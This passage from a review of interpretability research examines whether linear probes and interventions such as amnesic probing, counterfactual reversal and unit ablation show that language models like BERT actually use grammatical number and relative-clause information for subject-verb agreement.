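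*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports the use of controls but objects to this design. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so it doesn't resemble the linguistic task it is supposed to match.

Probes can use shortcuts other than memorising words. Datta and colleagues left out control tasks because none of their test words had appeared in the probes' training data. This prevents a probe from looking up a whole word. But a probe that reads a word's last token could still learn that words ending in "ness" contain at least two s's, and that would carry over to new words.

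The right control depends on which shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes vectors from different positions in a model's written reasoning, and vectors from earlier positions succeed more often. One control gives every vector from the same position the same random label, to measure how much a probe could gain from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had read more than position. The study of repeated apples would have needed new prompts to use the second control, because all its lists of the same length also had the same count.

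Even perfect probe accuracy can come entirely from a shortcut. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated three types of reasoning problem with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model, but differences in the problems' format explained the whole result. The model's reasoning did not vary between the three types, and experiments found no causal link between the separation and the reasoning.

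Controls of this kind test whether a probe reads the intended property, but not whether the model uses it.

### Why a probe can miss what the model uses

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a probe can't recover a property, the model presumably isn't relying on it. This inference is also risky, because the probe may be applied to the wrong part of the model or be unsuited to the format in which the property is encoded.

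Giulianelli and colleagues first trained probes on an LSTM's vectors for all the words in a sentence. These probes were poor at reading the subject's number between the subject and the verb. Yet the LSTM often predicted the right verb afterwards, so it must have stored the number somewhere. They then trained a separate probe for each position. A probe trained at the subject worked badly on later words, while probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked well on one another's positions. The LSTM seemed to store number in one format at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb.

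In another example, probes on the smallest models in Li and Kim's study did up to 13.4 points worse than sentence probability on the same minimal pairs. A model computes its probabilities from its hidden states, so those states must have contained the information that separated the pairs. The probe used only the vector at the final punctuation mark, whereas sentence probability depends on the vectors at every position. A simple difference between two averages may also be too crude a probe for some of these models. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights of their probes and chose the best layer, and their probes were generally more accurate.

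More flexible decoders can fail as well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes an experiment with function vectors, which researchers extract from a model while it works through examples of a task. Adding such a vector to the model's hidden states can make it perform the task on a new input. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model (7%), the vector steered the output even though the logit lens, a trained version of it and a two-layer probe all failed to decode the answer. In those few cases, a researcher who relied on the decoders would have wrongly dismissed the vector.

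## Interventions: which internal representations agreement depends on

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the model's vectors partway through a sentence and checking whether the predicted verb changes. Giulianelli and colleagues did this by correcting the states of their LSTM. Later experiments, mostly on BERT, found that agreement depends on the encoding of the subject's number only at certain layers and words. Elsewhere in the model, a probe can detect the number just as easily, but removing that information doesn't change the verb.

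### How to remove or reverse a property

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Run many sentences through the model, record the vectors at one layer, and label them for a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction w₁.
3. Remove each vector's component in that direction, which leaves h − (w₁ · h)w₁, and train a new probe on the result. This gives a second direction, w₂, at right angles to the first. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, or stop at a fixed number of directions.
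4. Run a test sentence up to the same layer, change its vector, and let the remaining layers compute the output as usual.
5. Repeat step 4 with the same number of random directions, to see how much damage comes from changing the vector at all.

With k directions, the change in step 4 is

h′ = h − α Σ_j (w_j · h) w_j

where j runs from 1 to k. Setting α to 1 removes the property, as far as linear probes can read it. Setting α to 2 reverses it, so that the vector for a singular subject moves to its mirror image on the plural side. A larger α also enlarges the reversed component, which at α = 5 is four times its original size.

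The choice of α can change the conclusion. In the invented model from the discussion of probes, the final vector (b, c) holds the number of the subject and the number of the nearest noun. The model chooses "swims" if 0.4b + 0.6c is positive. The table shows this value after changes to b alone.

| Subject | Nearest noun | Unchanged | Removed (α = 1) | Reversed (α = 2) | Reversed and enlarged (α = 5) |
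| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | Singular | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Singular | Plural | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Plural | Singular | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Plural | Plural | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Accuracy stays at 50% after both the removal and the exact reversal, although each changes every value in the table. The enlarged reversal makes every choice wrong, even though the nearest noun originally had more influence than the subject. So a model may use a property even if removing or reversing it leaves accuracy unchanged, and a large fall in accuracy under a strong intervention doesn't show that the property normally decides the answer.

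### Removing six properties from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed six properties from BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In their main test, they changed the last layer and hid no words, so BERT could see the word it had to predict and was 94% accurate before any removal.

| Property | Probing accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
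| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

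Probes recovered phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical relations, but removing information about phrase boundaries did not harm the model's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and the effect of removing the property was close to zero (p = 0.871). Elazar and colleagues conclude that probing accuracy does not indicate how important a property is for prediction.

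Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, since a rank correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant. The damage also increases with every increase in the number of directions removed, from 22 to 738. If we subtract the damage caused by removing random directions, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and the remaining damage rises to about 0.58, which is still not significant. Elazar and colleagues avoid ranking the properties by importance because they removed a different share of the vector for each.

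The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing. A probe identifies the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet BERT predicts words just as well after this information is removed. But this applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers reduced accuracy somewhat. BERT may use this information in earlier layers but not in the last.

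Accuracy also fell much more for some kinds of word than for others. When the word was hidden from the model, removing information about basic parts of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. An average over all words therefore doesn't reliably indicate the effect on one particular choice, such as between "swims" and "swim".

### Relative-clause boundaries

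The 2019 study found no link between agreement accuracy and how strongly models group relative clauses (RCs) together, but it left open whether models use what RCs have in common. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested one shared feature, the boundary between words inside and outside the clause.

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause and has to agree with "skater". A model that treated the verb as part of the relative clause would be expected to make it agree with "officers". Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one. They used past-tense sentences from the 2019 templates to keep information about agreement out of the probes' training data.

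They kept eight directions and changed the vector of the hidden verb at one layer at a time. One change moved it towards "inside the RC" and the other towards "outside". They also made the components in these directions four times as large. To measure the effect, they used the probability of error:

P(error) = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb))

The test sentences were mostly Marvin and Linzen's, with "is" and "are" as the only verbs. In the 12-layer BERT-base, the average probability of error was about 8% before any change. Moving the verb "inside" in layers 5 to 8 raised the probability of error in sentences with an attractor, by up to 14 percentage points at layer 7. Moving it "outside" lowered the probability by 2 points at most, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had got wrong, moving the verb "outside" lowered the probability of error by up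 to 16 points, and in some settings it corrected up to 30% of the mistakes.

The controls support the interpretation. Neither change had a significant effect in sentences without an attractor or without an RC, where the boundary should not matter. Changes along random directions had very small effects that did not fit the predictions. Probes detected the boundary with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the input vectors, but changing it had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

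The researchers then applied the directions from one type of RC to sentences with another. The pattern was similar, but the effects were smaller. BERT-base therefore seems to use a representation of RC boundaries that is partly shared between types and partly specific to each. For this model only, this is evidence against one explanation of the 2019 result, that models don't use what RCs have in common. The influence was also limited, since an increase from 8% to about 22% still leaves the right verb more likely in most sentences.

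The LSTMs in the 2019 study may be different, because they could use only the words before the verb and were trained on far less text than BERT.

The results also differ between versions of BERT, which is another reason for caution. In BERT-large, boundary directions had the predicted effect in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In three smaller versions, they had this effect in only one or two layers, where moving the verb "inside" raised the probability of error and moving it "outside" did not. The smallest version, which has two layers, showed the expected pattern in neither. Ravfogel and colleagues report transfer between RC types only for BERT-base, so smaller or less trained models may not have a shared representation to use.

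The 2019 score was meant to explain differences in accuracy between models, while the 2021 experiment changed a boundary within a single model.

### The subject's number, layer by layer

Relative-clause boundaries help a model identify the subject, but the verb's form depends on the subject's number. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) gave BERT-base Wikipedia sentences with the verb masked. They removed number information from its representation of either the subject or the masked verb, using directions learned separately for each. The table shows how many percentage points agreement accuracy fell.

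| Layer | Number removed at the subject | Number removed at the hidden verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (input vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at later layers. So agreement depends on the subject's vector up to about layer 8 and on the vector at the verb from layer 9.

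A linear probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including the last four, where removing that information from the subject's representation did not affect agreement. A study that compared models by probing the subject at layer 10 would therefore measure information that, at least in BERT-base, no longer affects the verb.

Removing number information may not affect agreement even at the right word, because BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing directions learned from nouns had no effect at the hidden verb, and removing directions learned from verbs had none at the subject. Lasri and colleagues also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together. It identified the number of both, but removing its directions at the hidden verb hardly affected agreement. Even a highly accurate probe can therefore detect a signal that the model does not use at that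 word.

To see how number gets from the subject to the verb, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer passes information between words. Blocking it between the verb and the subject lowered performance by at most about 10 points. Stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40 points, with the largest drop when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Much of the information about number evidently reaches the verb through other words.

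Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the model's encoding of subject number instead of removing it. This is a stricter test because any sufficiently damaging change could reduce accuracy to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two verbs, but accuracy falls far below 50% only if the model systematically chooses the wrong verb.

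They used BERT-base, sentences with relative clauses, and the verbs "is" and "are". Their main results are for eight directions and α = 5, the strongest setting they tried.

| Change | Agreement accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 91.7% |
| Number reversed at every word, layer 8 | 15.4% |
| Number reversed at the subject only, layer 8 | 57.5% |
| Number reversed at layer 12, with directions learned at the verb | 7.6% |

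Changes in layers 10 to 12 had no effect when they used directions learned at the subject. Changes at layer 12 that used directions learned at the verb brought accuracy close to zero, which fits the separate encodings that Lasri and colleagues found.

Results also depended on whether another word showed the subject's number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows before "is" that the subject is singular. In such sentences, reversing number at the subject alone reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 0 to 6. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular. Reversing number at the subject had no effect in these sentences, even when it was also reversed at "admires". The number information had apparently spread to other words as well, so an experiment that changed only these two could wrongly suggest that number is irrelevant.

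Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on 25 versions of BERT with different random starting weights and got similar results. They conclude that this linear encoding fully determines BERT's choice of verb. There is very strong evidence that the encoding can control the choice, but an enlarged reversal can't establish that it fully determines it. In the invented model above, the same value of α reduced accuracy to zero even though the subject's number was the weaker of two influences. Smaller values of α had similar but weaker effects in BERT. Hao and Linzen also acknowledge that word meaning or the wider context could influence agreement in natural text, which their templates don't test.

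### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar evidence in seven decoders with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. It searches for individual units, meaning single numbers in a layer's output, instead of directions that combine many units.

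For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs, they recorded every unit's value at the last token of each grammatical and ungrammatical sentence. They then used a t-test on the absolute values to find the units that differed most between the two groups, and selected the top 1% for each set, which is 870 units in Gemma 3 4B. When they split a set in half and repeated the search on each half, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the set, compared with 1% expected by chance.

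They then set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on pairs not used in the search. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, over all 67 sets and all seven models, along with results for other versions of the test.

| Change | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1% of units set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
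| 5% of units set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| 1% of units set to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

The selected units always mattered more than random ones, but the size of the difference depended on the method and the model. Setting 1% of units to zero lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent. In the other four models, accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points.

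These averages cover all of BLiMP, so they don't show how strongly agreement depends on the selected units. They are much smaller than the effects in BERT, perhaps partly because a direction can be spread over many units, most of which would fall outside the top 1%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that selecting individual units can miss such distributed representations.

How reliably the same units were found did not predict how much a model depended on them. Across the 67 sets, the overlap between the units found in the two halves did not correlate significantly with the effect of setting the units to zero (r = 0.16, p = 0.18).

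The main finding concerns the overlap between the units selected for different kinds of agreement. The table shows the average share of these units that two BLiMP sets have in common.

| Kind of agreement | Sets of the same kind | Other kinds of agreement | Other grammatical phenomena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun ("these farmers") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
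| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

The models thus seem to distinguish agreement as a category to some extent. Most other categories in BLiMP, including quantifiers (2.1%) and irregular forms (4.3%), had much less internal overlap.

Some of the shared units may respond to changes in individual words rather than to grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, keeping the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these replacements had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. This is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, as they point out, but higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena.

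They also tested other languages in Gemma. On average, English and Russian agreement sets shared about 10% of their units, and English and Chinese sets about 2%. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the Chinese sentences tested pronouns and classifiers, words that link numerals to nouns. For subject-verb agreement, overlap between languages ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton.

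Among 57 languages with complete grammatical data, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units (rank correlation 0.46). Each language appears in many of the 1,586 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁸³ greatly overstates the certainty. The correlation may also partly reflect similar words and spellings, since related languages tend to share vocabulary and an alphabet.

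The study did not test whether disabling the English agreement units would harm agreement in Russian, or even whether disabling the subject-verb units would harm agreement between English determiners and nouns. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say that further interventions are needed to establish how important the shared units are. For now, the overlap shows that the same units respond to different kinds of agreement, but not that the models rely on them for each kind.

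### Side effects and missed information

Removing a property can also remove information that correlates with it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by adding the correct label back to the altered vectors in a different form and training the output layer to use it. Accuracy recovered for five of the six properties. For grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so the removal had probably taken other information too. A full recovery doesn't prove that nothing else was lost, since the new label and extra training may have compensated for the loss.

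Random directions control for the number of dimensions changed, but not for how much of the vectors' variance those dimensions account for. In a vector of 768 numbers, a random direction accounts for 1/768 of the variance on average, while a direction learned by a probe may account for much more. A stricter control would use directions that account for as much variance as the learned ones but contain no information about the property.

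Strong changes can also produce vectors unlike any that the model normally computes. When Ravfogel and colleagues enlarged the RC components six or eight times instead of four, the probability of error began to rise in sentences where RC boundaries should not matter. Hao and Linzen checked for side effects by changing words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions. BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas the same change along eight random directions increased its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, by a factor of about 53. The number directions are therefore quite selective, but the test doesn't show that the altered vectors of nouns and verbs were realistic. Words without grammatical number probably have small components in those directions, so multiplying these components by −4 would change their vectors little.

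A model may use a property even if trying to remove it from a layer has no effect. Linear probes may miss part of the information, and later layers may restore what was removed. Elazar and colleagues found that after they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could often recover most of it when the words were visible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that later parts of a model can partly compensate for a disabled component. When they do, the measured effect combines what the component normally does with how the rest of the model responds to its absence.

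If a vector encodes grammatical structure in two places, a probe can also succeed by reading only one of them, while the model uses the other. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes training probes with random parts of the vector switched off, so that they learn to use all the copies. An intervention based on such a probe should then change every copy.

### Different probes, different models

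The outcome of an intervention can depend on the probe. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used structural probes on sentences with two possible readings. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the verb can be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, or "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. The researchers adjusted BERT-large's vectors in small steps until the probe's output matched the syntax tree for one reading, then had the model predict the verb.

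One intervention used a probe for the distance between words in the syntax tree. The best version of this probe had three layers instead of a single linear map. As expected, changing the model's vectors to match the plural reading made plural verbs more likely, in layers 6 to 14 of 24 and some others. A probe for each word's depth in the tree also recovered syntax well, but changing the vectors with it had no consistent effect.

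Tucker and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. The probes were again accurate, but the interventions had smaller and inconsistent effects on the model's answers, so it may not use the syntax that the probes detected. Because the two experiments used different tasks and test sentences, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

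The distance-probe result indicates that tree distances can influence a verb's number in at least one model, although tree scores from similar probes did not predict agreement accuracy in the 32-model study. The two results are compatible because both verbs are grammatical in these ambiguous sentences, so Tucker and colleagues measured a change in the model's preference, not its accuracy.

An intervention can show that one model uses a representation without explaining why another model is more accurate. Hao and Linzen reversed the subject's number in 25 versions of BERT, and all of them responded similarly. If the versions all rely on number equally, that reliance cannot explain any differences in their accuracy. To link reliance to accuracy, researchers would have to measure the effect of the same intervention in many models that differ in accuracy, and none of these studies did so.
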